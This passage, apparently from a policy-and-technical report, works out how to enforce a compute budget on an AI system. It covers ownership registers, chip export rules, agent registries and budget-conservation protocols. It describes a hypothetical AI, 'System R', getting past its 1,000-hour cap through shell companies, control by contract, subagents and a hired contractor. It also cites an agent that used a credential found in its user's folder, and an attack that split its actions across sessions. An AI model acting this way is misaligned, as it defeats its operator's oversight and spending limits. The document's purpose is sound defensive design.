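System R's total of 2,150 accelerator-hours depends on facts that the operator has to find out. If the operator doesn't know that Company A owns half of Company B, the total will be 400 hours too low, and a better attribution rule won't correct it. Tax authorities, banks and exporters have the same problem. Governments have tried to reduce it by requiring companies to name their owners, banks to identify their customers, and sellers to ask questions before they sell.

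### Registers of beneficial owners

An ordinary company register lists shareholders, who may be nominees or other companies. A beneficial-ownership register is meant to list the people behind them. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives the usual test as holding at least 25% of the shares, votes or other ownership interests, and adds anyone who controls or benefits from the company in another way. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, the American definition also combines a 25% threshold with a test of "substantial control".

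Owners can easily stay below the 25% ownership threshold. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches it. In Malta, where the threshold is more than 25%, four people can each own exactly 25% without reaching it. If the shareholders are all nominees for somebody else, that person controls the company and belongs on the register, but will appear there only if someone discovers the arrangement and reports it.

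The company itself usually has to establish who owns and controls it. Mondaq's *Malta’s Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026* explains that since July 2026 a Maltese company has had to look beyond its list of shareholders and take "reasonable and proactive steps" to find out whether anyone else controls it, for example through a shareholders' agreement or a right to appoint directors. However, a company is unlikely to search thoroughly if a hidden owner runs it.

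A company that can't identify any beneficial owner normally enters a senior manager in the register instead. Every company then has a name listed, but some of the people named own no part of the company. A program that reads the register should treat these senior manager entries as missing data.

Registers also list only human beings. In the running example, R can own shares, but a register could not list R as the owner of A, so the entry might name someone behind R's operator or one of A's managers. Even a perfect register would contain nothing about Contractor H or R2, because neither is a company, and it would record percentages of companies rather than accelerator-hours.

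### What remains of the American register

Congress created a federal register of companies' beneficial owners through the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. Reporting began in January 2024 and initially covered tens of millions of companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, federal courts then suspended the reporting requirement, which came back into force in February 2025. The next month FinCEN, which runs the register, exempted all domestic companies under an interim rule. A final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026.

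Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they report only their non-American owners. A foreign company with only American owners files a report about itself but names no owners. FinCEN is also deleting what Americans had already reported. If A, B and D were American companies, the federal register would be no use to R's operator.

The Act is still law, and a later administration could restore reporting, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* points out. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that domestic companies might have to report again if the states win. But if reporting resumed, FinCEN would have to collect the deleted information again.

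FinCEN justified the exemption partly by saying that the authorities can obtain information about owners elsewhere. Banks are one such source, because they must identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. In February 2026, however, FinCEN let banks limit these checks to a company's first account, cases where the bank learns something that casts doubt on what it was told, and cases where its own risk procedures require another check. If R bought its half of A after A opened its first account, the bank's record could be out of date for years, but R's operator needs the facts every month.

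### Who may look in Europe

European countries still collect ownership information but have closed much of it to the public. A 2015 EU directive required the registers but gave outsiders access only if they could show a "legitimate interest", which it did not define. A 2018 amendment opened company registers to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this public access because it let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances.

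At least eight countries suspended public access immediately, according to Transparency International EU, a campaign group that wants the registers open. Fourteen formally kept it, but users often had to identify themselves, pay, or download entries one at a time. The group thinks the privacy worries are overstated because the registers don't show anyone's net worth. In 2018 its Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to find that the Czech prime minister had been the sole beneficiary of a large farming company.

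A 2024 directive made access to beneficial ownership registers depend on having a legitimate interest. It presumes that some groups have one, including journalists, civil society organisations, academics and people likely to do business with the company concerned, but they still have to apply. In Ireland, the registrar has 12 working days to decide and gives successful applicants a certificate that lasts three years, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*.

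Countries had until 10 July 2026 to adopt these access rules. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 that had not declared full adoption. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked all 18 when the reply deadline passed and found that only Austria had new rules in force. Some others, such as France and Luxembourg, already ran their own access schemes. Bulgaria's data are still freely available, but Соколова and Николов (2026), in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС*, report that the country will close access to them by 17 December 2027.

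An AI operator fits badly into this scheme. Under the Irish rules, even a prospective business partner must be acting for a purpose connected with preventing money laundering or terrorist financing, and keeping an AI system within its budget is not such a purpose.

Proportional attribution is also difficult because it requires data on small stakes as well as large ones. In September 2026 the Court of Justice criticised a Latvian law that made public the details of all shareholders, including minority shareholders, in certain companies. Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* reads the judgment as an objection to indiscriminate access, not to transparency itself. R's operator could avoid relying on the registers by letting R buy shares only in companies that agree to supply their full ownership records each month.

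### Checking what people report

An open register can still be wrong. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), Global Witness, another campaign group, found about 4,000 owners on Britain's register who were listed as under two years old. Many of these ages were probably typing errors, but they show that nobody had checked the dates. In November 2025, Britain began to require owners and directors to verify their identities. This removes invented people, but a nominee with a genuine passport still passes the check.

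Some evidence suggests that ownership registers change behaviour. Luxembourg opened its register in 2019, and in 2020 more companies deregistered than registered there for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive the financial centre had been. That may be right, but the pandemic also began in 2020, and one country's total can't separate its effect from the register's.

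The best-known test of identity checks is a field experiment that Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman reported in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. International standards required these firms to establish who their customers were.

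The researchers varied the emails at random. Some senders came from low-risk countries such as Norway. Others appeared to be government procurement workers from a country known for corruption, or had a profile that suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules made little difference, but offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

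The percentages cover only firms that replied, so they leave out any that ignored a suspicious email. The emails are well over a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The result still matters for AI systems because a customer needs only one careless firm, and an AI system could write to all 3,700 firms in an afternoon. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, the chance of at least one such firm among ten replies is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%.

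An AI system might be able to form a company without a careless firm's help. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel, who researches beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, considers an AI agent that forms a company online using a false name and a fake passport image. Many countries allow such remote applications, and in Estonia they can take less than two hours. Knobel proposes that countries require every company to have at least one verified human who is accountable for it, and suspend remote formation until they can reliably detect fakes.

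Knobel would repeat the check whenever a company changes owners, because an agent could otherwise avoid it by buying an existing company. He recognises that an agent could still hire a person to turn up, but a court could then hold that person liable. Someone enforcing a budget could also compare that person's name with those of the people R pays.

### When the percentage is missing

Even if these sources work well, some facts will be missing, and a program that calculates R's total will need a value to use in their place. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which restricts exports to companies at least half owned by listed parties, covers this problem in Red Flag 29, which applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer but can't determine whether the stake reaches 50%. The exporter must then find out, obtain a licence, or confirm that a licence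 exception covers the sale, as the National Law Review explains, and may not assume that the stake is below 50%.

The alternative is to presume no ownership until someone proves it. To compare the two, take only R's own 600 hours, A's 200 and B's 400, and count all of a company's hours if ownership is 50% or more. Suppose the operator knows that A owns part of B, but not how much.

| Treatment of B's 400 hours | R's total | If A in fact owns 50% of B | If A in fact owns 10% of B |
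|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out until someone proves the stake | 800 | R can buy 200 more and reach 1,400 | The total is right |
| Count them until someone disproves the stake | 1,200 | The total is right | R must stop buying, although it has 200 hours to spare |
| Follow Red Flag 29 | Undecided | R waits, and the operator then counts the hours | R waits, and then buys |

If the probability that the hours belong in R's total is p, the harm from wrongly leaving them out is U, and the harm from wrongly counting them is V, then counting them is the better guess when

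pU > (1 − p)V, or p > V / (U + V)

If an operator thinks an undercount is nine times as bad as an overcount, it should count the hours whenever the probability that they belong in the budget exceeds 10%. An operator whose budget exists only to control spending might treat the two errors as equally bad and count the hours when that probability exceeds 50%.

The formula treats p as fixed, but R can influence it. If missing records count in R's favour, R does better by dealing with companies that keep poor ones. If the hours count until someone disproves the stake, R has a reason to obtain the share register, and R is usually better placed than the operator to ask for it.

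Outsiders could also exploit a rule that counts everything until someone disproves it. A rival could give R one share in a private company with 50,000 accelerator-hours and refuse to reveal how many shares exist. R would be far over its cap until somebody obtained the figure. The operator could prevent this by not counting shares that R refuses as soon as it learns of them.

Red Flag 29 applies only when an exporter has some knowledge of a customer's ownership, and an exporter who never asks about the owners will not learn that one of them is listed. The exporter's strict liability partly makes up for this. Nobody can hold an operator liable in this way unless it answers to a regulator, so its procedures should specify which records it will search each month. The Affiliates Rule is still suspended, so there is little experience of how exporters apply Red Flag 29.

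### What chip sellers have had to ask since November 2026

Another export rule treats missing information as evidence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had apparently been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires a licence for chips going to data centres that serve such companies on a large scale.

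The bureau expects a seller to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the question first. Unlike Red Flag 29, this presumption doesn't require the exporter to already know of a listed owner.

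The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts to serve a restricted company on this scale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original shipment. Anyone who supplies the chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers who use an exemption to ship chips to American-owned companies in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, must also report each month on the recipients, their ultimate parent companies and the number of chips sent, as the National Law Review explains.

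Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Katten advises data centres to add up the computing they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites. R's operator wants nearly the same calculation, and a data centre can do it mostly from its own allocation records.

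The rule's threshold is much too high for a budget like R's, though. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running all day for 30 days, those chips would provide 540,000 accelerator-hours, about 250 times R's total. A threshold that high would not catch H's 150 hours. The rule is also too new for anyone to know how truthfully data centres will answer.

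### Identifiers for agents

Customer checks identify a person or a company, but R's operator needs to know which AI system placed an order. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, even a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

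In August 2026 Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a more detailed design from a workshop of 25 researchers, AI developers, regulators and others. An agent would register with a third-party registry and name the person or company responsible for it. It would receive an identifier that works like a licence plate: a seller couldn't tell from it who is responsible, but could ask the registry to trace the agent if something went wrong. A separate profile would list the models the agent uses, what it may do and who gave it permission.

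Existing and proposed technical standards cover many parts of the system, including narrow permissions that an owner can withdraw, proof that a user intended a payment, and lasting records of what an agent did. Hadfield and colleagues therefore think industry could start without new legislation, though they describe current efforts as early-stage. They also want the system to record an agent's ancestry, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and some may exist for only 20 milliseconds. That record would help R's operator find R2 and any subagents.

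Some features that protect privacy would make a budget harder to enforce. The proposal calls its identifiers "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each recipient gets a different one. If R bought 75 hours from each of two suppliers, the suppliers could not tell from the identifiers that they had the same customer. Only the registry could add the purchases together, and its job under the proposal is to trace agents, not to total their purchases. Sellers could also choose not to check identity, so an agent that wanted to stay anonymous could look for a seller that didn't.

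### Refusing agents without an identifier

An August 2026 essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, which James Broughel discusses in his newsletter, concerns "untethered" AI agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. An agent might become untethered because its creator died or its nominal owner is an empty company. No one can fine or imprison such an agent, but it still has to buy computing and move money. Cowen and Pearson would therefore make computing providers, payment firms and others check who they deal with, by holding them liable for dealing with an agent that has not registered and put up capital. They compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away.

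Enforcement through intermediaries has a mixed record. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The department ended the programme in 2017. Broughel thinks that officials chose the wrong targets and acted without a statute, but that the method is legitimate if a public law authorises it against conduct that nobody defends. Those conditions answer the complaint about Choke Point, but a duty to refuse unregistered agents would also affect hobbyists who run harmless programs on their own machines.

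Cowen and Pearson concede that agents can escape through private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency, so the agents that register may be those that were mostly law-abiding already. Broughel replies that this is true of most regulation. Banks still check their customers although some people forge documents, and a rule can be worthwhile if it improves behaviour at the margin. Hadfield and colleagues worry more that strict limits on payments could push excluded agents towards cryptocurrency, which has little oversight and no way to reverse a transaction. They suggest that developers could train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human authorises it, but this wouldn't restrain an agent whose owner had trained it differently.

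Broughel also suggests a small fee on every transaction an agent makes, collected by computing providers and payment firms. He has spam-like abuse in mind, but a fee would discourage split purchases too. At $2 an hour, 600 hours cost $1,200. A fee of $1 per purchase would add $8 if R bought the hours in eight lots, and $600 if it bought them one at a time.

R has a known operator who could register it, so it is not untethered. If suppliers refused unregistered agents, any purchase R made openly would carry its identifier, and the operator could ask the registry for a list. But H is a person with a genuine passport and his own bank account, so a computing provider could check both, find nothing wrong and rent him the 150 hours.

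## Writing attribution rules that a machine can check

Once System R's operator has the share registers, contracts and purchase logs, a program still needs an exact rule for turning them into one total. Researchers have already built part of such a rule into systems that divide a budget among subagents. Those systems don't cover companies, nominees or copies, so the operator has to add the legal rules as further clauses.

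### Passing a budget down to subagents

*Agent Contracts* gives each agent a contract that limits its tokens, calls, time and money. An agent can issue contracts to subagents, but the parts may not exceed the whole. If a parent with budget B gives its subagents b₁, b₂ and so on, then for every resource

Σⱼ bⱼ ≤ B

The paper calls this a conservation law. It also applies when a subagent starts its own subagents, so adding subagents never enlarges the total. The parent typically holds back 10–15% for unexpected use, and whatever a subagent doesn't use returns to a shared pool.

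In the paper's main test of this law, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, one after another. The shares never added up to more than the total. In one run, however, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This is consistent with the law, which covers what the agents receive, not what they use. Providers report token use only after a model call finishes, so the monitor can block the next call but cannot interrupt the current one.

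An operator can prevent this by reserving, before each call, the most tokens it could use. If an agent has 5,000 tokens left and a call might use 8,000, the monitor refuses the call or shortens it. Some of the budget then goes unused.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the planned tree of agents in one pass before any model runs. It rejects the plan if what any parent uses itself, plus what it allocates to its subagents, exceeds its budget. Each budget limits rounds of reasoning, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. In one example, the top agent has 500,000 tokens and 100 tool calls, and its three subagents' limits total 160,000 tokens and 100 calls. The plan passes, but one more tool call for any subagent would make it fail.

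The paper proves that a plan that passes the check cannot exceed the top agent's budget, however often the subagents retry. The proof assumes that every tool uses a fixed amount of the budget, that searches stop at a fixed depth, and that an agent always chooses among finitely many actions. When the amount a tool uses varies, the first assumption fails and the proof limits only the expected total. Banks exploited the same weakness in the 2003 accounting rule. For example, a plan that uses 1,800 hours half the time and none otherwise has an expected total of 900 hours, which is under a cap of 1,000. The paper also sketches a stronger guarantee, that a large overrun is unlikely, for cases where there is a maximum amount each step can use.

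*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings, including one on computing cost and one on the number of irreversible actions. Each ceiling can only stay the same or fall as authority passes from a user to an agent and on to its subagents. Each subagent also inherits the record of what the agents above it have spent. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, no subagent can reach a resource that the agent directly above it could not reach, although no computer has checked the proof.

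This result compares agents along a single chain. If a parent with a ceiling of 1,000 hours had ten subagents with ceilings of 900 each, they would satisfy a rule that ceilings may not rise, but could use 9,000 hours in total unless they also shared one running count. Muruaga's system also starts a new record for each session. In tests Muruaga designed, the system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants aimed at forbidden outcomes. The other succeeded by splitting its actions between two sessions. R could split its purchases the same way, so its operator should keep the rolling total across sessions.

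### When messages get lost

Returning unused budget to a pool can also let an agent overspend. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. The first worker makes its payment. The second sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that this worker has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. The first worker uses that allowance to make another payment. Then the second worker's delayed payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

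No waiting time solves this, because the controller cannot tell a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the payment on the books until the gateway, the checkpoint through which all payments pass, sends either a signed receipt or proof that the payment has not happened and no longer can. If neither arrives, the agent loses that part of its budget for good. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states:

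available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Zhu and Wang checked the design in TLA+, a language for describing a system so that a program can explore every state the system can reach. With two units of budget and two actors, the program explored 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they changed the design to refund units after a timeout, the program found a failure at a depth of four. Exhaustively searching such a small model helps find design errors but doesn't cover larger systems, for which Zhu and Wang rely on hand proofs under nine assumptions.

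They also prove that two workers who have lost contact cannot both be free to spend the same unassigned unit. An operator has to either divide the budget beforehand, which leaves hours unused when a worker is idle, or make workers wait until they reconnect.

| System | When it checks | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Contracts* | Between calls | Subagents' shares stay within the parent's budget | A monitor records every call, and one call may overshoot |
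| Talluri and colleagues | Before the first call | Total use stays within the top budget | Fixed tool costs, searches of limited depth, finitely many actions |
| Muruaga | Before each action | A subagent can reach no more than the agent above it | Every action passes the gateway, and spending carries down the chain |
| Zhu and Wang | Before each action, and until its outcome is certain | Completed and uncertain actions together stay within the budget | Nine conditions, including a maximum charge per action and no way round the gateway |

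### What the gateway leaves out

All four systems count only what passes through a point that the operator monitors. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude from their theorem anything an agent does through covert channels or with credentials of its own. The coding agent that found the key to a metered account in its user's folder had such a credential.

For R, a perfect gateway would record the 600 hours in R's own account. It might also record what R paid for its half of Company A and to Contractor H, but as money rather than computing. R paid nothing for Company B's 400 hours. R2 has its own budget, so its 500 hours would pass a separate check. The gateway could therefore correctly certify that R and its subagents had stayed below 1,000 hours in a month when R commanded 2,150.

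The records are still useful, because R normally has to pay somebody, sign something or send an instruction to acquire hours elsewhere. If the gateway logs those actions, the operator knows which companies and people to investigate. A program can then apply the ownership rules to what the operator finds.

### Ownership as a growing set

For threshold attribution, the program builds a set of entities whose hours count in full:

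1. Start with a set that contains only R.
2. Add every entity in which the members of the set together own at least half.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The first round adds A, the second adds B, and the third adds nothing, so the total is again 1,200 hours. If the same procedure starts from a blocked person instead of R, it gives the sanctions office's answer in all five of the office's published examples, so those examples are a convenient first test of the code.

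The procedure always ends because every round except the last adds at least one company, so 1,000 companies need at most 1,001 rounds. The order in which the program works doesn't change the answer, because members never leave and a larger set can only own more. Suppose programs A and B work in different orders, and A finishes with companies that B lacks. When the first of these companies joined A's set, every existing member of that set was also in B's final set. B's final set therefore owns at least half of that company too, so B stopped too early.

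Computer scientists have studied this calculation for decades as the company control problem. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020) calls it a well-known challenge because the definition of control refers to itself and also contains a sum. The paper shows that the answer is the "least fixed point", here the smallest set that satisfies the rule. *The Vadalog System* (2018) expresses the calculation in a few lines of a database language and reports that an industrial partner has a similar application. In an example from *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a person owns 30% of a company directly and controls a second company that owns another 31%, so she controls the first company with 61%.

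These papers require more than 50%, whereas the sanctions office requires 50% or more. R owns exactly half of A, so the choice between these thresholds decides whether 600 hours count. The program should also compare whole numbers of shares rather than rounded percentages, since a stake of 49.996% appears as 50.00% in a report with two decimal places.

The procedure still ends when ownership is circular, but its result can depend on where it starts. Suppose company K owns 60% of company L, L owns 60% of K, and R owns 10% of K. A program that starts from R finds only the 10% stake and adds neither company. A program that starts with every company and removes those that fail the test keeps both, because each has a majority owner in the set. The budget therefore has to specify that the program starts from R and adds companies that pass the test.

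Leaving K and L out is right if R has no influence over their managers, but wrong if R's associates manage both companies, because the other shareholders own only 30% of K and 40% of L and can't outvote them. No calculation from shareholdings can distinguish the two cases, so a separate clause has to cover control.

Exemptions can also make the result depend on which company the program checks first. This happens if one clause exempts K whenever L counts and another exempts L whenever K counts. Exemptions should therefore depend only on facts settled before the program starts, such as a reviewer's written approval.

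### Ownership as a system of equations

Proportional attribution needs a percentage for every company. Let W be a matrix, a table of numbers, in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the share of company j that holder i owns. Multiplying W by itself gives the shares that each holder has through one intermediate company, W³ gives those through two, and so on. The sum of them all is

I + W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹

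where I is the identity matrix, which counts each holder's own hours once. R's row of the result contains 1 for R itself, 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.4 for D. Multiplying these by the hours gives 600 + 100 + 100 + 120 = 920, the same as following each chain by hand.

With circular ownership the chains never end, but the sum usually still has a limit. R owns 10% of K directly. Each trip round the circle from K to L and back adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the previous amount, so R's share of K is

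10% × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + …) = 10% / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 15.6%

and its share of L is 60% of that, or about 9.4%.

The sum has a limit if the largest eigenvalue of W, which measures how much W can enlarge a quantity when applied repeatedly, is below one. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) gives this condition and adds that ownership networks always meet it, which is true as long as no group of companies owns all of its own shares. An AI system that could design its own network might create such a group. If K and L each owned 100% of the other, the equations would require only that R's share of K equal its share of L. Any number would satisfy them, and the inverse would not exist. The program can avoid this problem by starting from zero and adding one round of ownership at a time, which gives R no share of either company. It should also alert a person, because somebody must be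 running K and L even if nobody outside owns them.

The formula can also give too high a figure. *The network of global corporate control* (2011) warns that a similar calculation severely overestimates the control held by companies in an ownership circle and by the shareholders above them. Suppose R could issue shares and A owned 20% of them. R would then own 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of itself through A, and the formula would count R's own 600 hours as 600 / (1 − 0.1), or about 667. The program can prevent this by treating R and the rest of the growing set as a single owner, counting their hours once, and using the equations only for companies outside the set.

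### The finished rule

The finished rule combines both methods and adds the clauses that R2, Company D and Contractor H require:

1. **Systems.** The set starts with R. It also includes every subagent that a member starts and every system with the same operator, unless a person approved a separate allowance for that system in advance.
2. **Ownership.** An entity joins the set when the members together own at least half of it. Shares that a member has an option to buy count as owned, and a member's highest stake on any day counts for the whole month.
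3. **Control.** Hours count in full if a member can decide what they do, whoever holds them.
4. **Minority stakes.** For every other entity, the members' proportional share counts, but only of hours that the control clause has not already counted.
5. **Sales.** A holding leaves the total only after a reviewer approves its removal.
6. **Purchases.** A new purchase needs approval if it would bring the members' unapproved purchases over seven days above 100 hours.

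The clause on systems adds R2 to the set but not the operator, because otherwise every computer in the operator's business would count against R. The program has to repeat the first two clauses together, because a system added to the set may own shares. If R2 owned 10% of D, R and R2 would together own half of D, so D and any subsidiaries would also join the set.

Options can make the stakes in one company add up to more than 100%, because the current owner and the option holder both count as owning the same shares. This does no harm under the ownership clause, which only checks whether the members own at least half. Under the clause on minority stakes, the program should cap the members' share at 100%.

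The control clause depends on a person reading each contract and declaring how many hours R can direct, using the operator's list of rights that count as control. Leaving an item off such a list can let many violations through. Muruaga used a list of forbidden pairs of actions to block all 544 data-theft attacks in a public set of tests, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing from the list.

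For minority stakes the rule uses ordinary percentages. The stricter version, which gave 1,014 hours after R sold one point of A, counted 49% of everything A and B held, as if A owned all of B instead of half. Applied throughout a network, that method would treat the 60% stakes of K and L as 100% stakes, and the equations would no longer work. The simpler version is less strict. If R sold one point of A and a reviewer approved, the two companies would add 98 hours each from the following month, for a total of 196 instead of the 294 under the stricter version.

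### The account for System R

On the month's records, the program produces this account:

| Step | Clause | Fact in the records | Hours added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems | R holds 600 hours in its own account | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | Systems | R2 has the same operator and no separate allowance | 500 | 1,100 |
| 3 | Ownership | R owns 50% of A | 200 | 1,300 |
| 4 | Ownership | A, now a member, owns 50% of B | 400 | 1,700 |
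| 5 | Ownership | The members own only 40% of D, so D doesn't join | 0 | 1,700 |
| 6 | Control | By contract, R decides how D uses 300 hours | 300 | 2,000 |
| 7 | Control | H rents 150 hours on R's instructions and for R's use | 150 | 2,150 |
| 8 | Minority stakes | The control clause has already counted all of D's hours | 0 | 2,150 |

R is 1,150 hours over its cap. D appears in three steps, but each of its hours counts only once. If R's contract covered only 100 of D's hours, the control clause would add those 100 and the clause on minority stakes would add 40% of the other 200. D would then contribute 180 hours, and the total would be 2,030.

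The purchase clause applies separately from the cap. It covers H's rental as well as R's daily purchases, because R arranged the rental. If H rented all 150 hours in one transaction, that purchase alone exceeded 100 hours, and R should have asked before giving the instruction.

No clause subtracts anything without a reviewer's approval, so an additional holding can never lower the total. A total calculated from accurate but incomplete records is therefore a minimum. If the operator had never discovered that A owns half of B, the program would have reported 1,750 hours, which is too low but still proves that R is over its 1,000-hour cap. The operator can act on a violation straight away, but it needs the presumptions about missing records before it can certify compliance, because those records might raise a total that is below the cap.

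### Tax law as code

Programmers have already translated provisions like these into code. *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for law and shows that it can express complex sections of the US tax code and the calculation of French family benefits. Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes with exceptions to those. The language has the same structure because its designers based it on prioritised default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception with higher priority does.

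The clause on systems would fit this structure well. Its general rule is that every system that shares R's operator counts, and its exception is for systems with an approved separate allowance. The operator could add a higher-priority exception that cancels the allowance if transfer records show that hours were transferred between the two systems. All three conditions are facts that the program can read before it starts building the set.

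Catala's designers also proved that their method of translating Catala code into simpler code preserves its meaning, and they checked the proof with F*, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The proof rules out errors in the translation method, but a programmer could still misread the statute, so Catala code follows the wording of the law closely enough for lawyers to compare the two.

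Tax and benefit calculations suit automation because much of the work is applying rates and thresholds to known amounts. But the American tax code also contains the economic substance doctrine, which requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's position "in a meaningful way". No programming language can calculate whether it did, so the program would need a person to enter yes or no. The code could then apply the consequences, such as the size of the penalty.

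### Which legal rules a program can apply

The table sorts the legal rules by what a program would need to apply them. Rules in the first group need only complete and accurate records. Rules in the second group need someone to certify a particular fact, after which the program can finish the calculation. In the third group, the main question needs judgement.

| Legal rule | What decides the result |
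|---|---|
| **Checkable from records** | |
| Section 544 (proportional attribution) | Shareholdings |
| 50 Percent Rule and Affiliates Rule | Shareholdings at each link |
| Entity List under the "legally distinct" standard | The name and legal identity of the company |
| Section 1563 (companies with the same owners) | Share registers |
| 10% ownership test for commodity traders | Shareholdings |
| Canadian share test of control | Votes for the board |
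| Same-day cash total | Dates, amounts and customers |
| Computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 | Operations used for each model |
| Option rule in section 318 | Option contracts |
| **Checkable once someone certifies a fact** | |
| 50% test in section 318 | What each class of shares is worth |
| The 3% test in Enron's time | Whether the outside owner is independent and has money at risk |
| FIN 46, as issued in 2003 | The estimate of expected losses and returns |
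| Exemption for independent traders | Whether they decide separately |
| Agents and nominees | Who pays, gives instructions and bears losses |
| Related cash payments within 12 months | Which payments belong together |
| Binding-commitment test for linked steps | Whether the contracts on file are the whole agreement |
| Beneficial-ownership registers | Who stands behind the named shareholders |
| Red Flag 29 | The size of the unknown stake |
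| Export rule on remote access to chips | Who the data centre's customers are, and who owns them |
| **Dependent on judgement** | |
| IFRS 10 and the current US test, without a majority of votes | Whether a holder's rights give it power over what matters |
| Affiliates under SB 53 | Whether one company controls another |
| Investor groups and implied agreements between traders | Whether they are acting together |
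| "Substantially identical" trading strategies | How much similarity is enough |
| Structuring | Why the customer split the transactions |
| End-result and interdependence tests for linked steps | What the parties planned, and whether one step makes sense alone |
| *Gregory* and economic substance | Whether anything changed apart from the tax |
| British and Canadian GAARs, including *Deans Knight* | Whether the arrangement is abusive |
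| Sham transactions under sanctions | Whether the former owner still has an interest |
| Designation of AI models below the AI Act's threshold | Whether their capabilities are equivalent |

A drafter can move a rule into an easier group by replacing its main question with a narrower one. The test for structuring depends on purpose, but the rolling total needs only dates and amounts. Deciding who has control under IFRS 10 takes judgement, whereas the budget's control clause needs only a certificate that R has one of the listed rights. The narrower rule is also easier to avoid, since R can look for a form of influence that isn't on the list.

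Certificates need safeguards because the program accepts them without checking them. Each one should name the person who checked the fact and the documents that person read. It should also expire, since R can renegotiate its contract with D at any time. If a certificate that R directs only 100 of D's 300 hours expires, the program should go back to counting all 300.

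## Testing the rules for remaining loopholes

The finished rule gives the right total for the arrangement its drafters considered. System R may find others, so the operator should search for them first. Researchers have tried to automate this kind of search for tax law, and most of their methods also work on a resource budget.

### Pairs that should get the same total

Testers normally compare a program's output with the right answer. For a tax return, only an expert can say what the right answer is, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the program's outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of an angle, but does know that adding a full turn to the angle must leave the sine unchanged.

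Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for American tax returns. They wrote 16 relations based on the tax authority's publications. One of them says that if taxpayers x and y differ only in age, and x is at least as old as y, x's refund F must be at least as large:

x.age ≥ y.age ⟹ F(x) ≥ F(y)

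A search program then generated tens of thousands of test cases. Among other errors, it found that the 2020 version did not properly check the income limit for a credit meant for low earners.

For a resource budget, the basic relation is that two arrangements which let R use the same number of hours, U, must have the same total, T:

U(x) = U(y) ⟹ T(x) = T(y)

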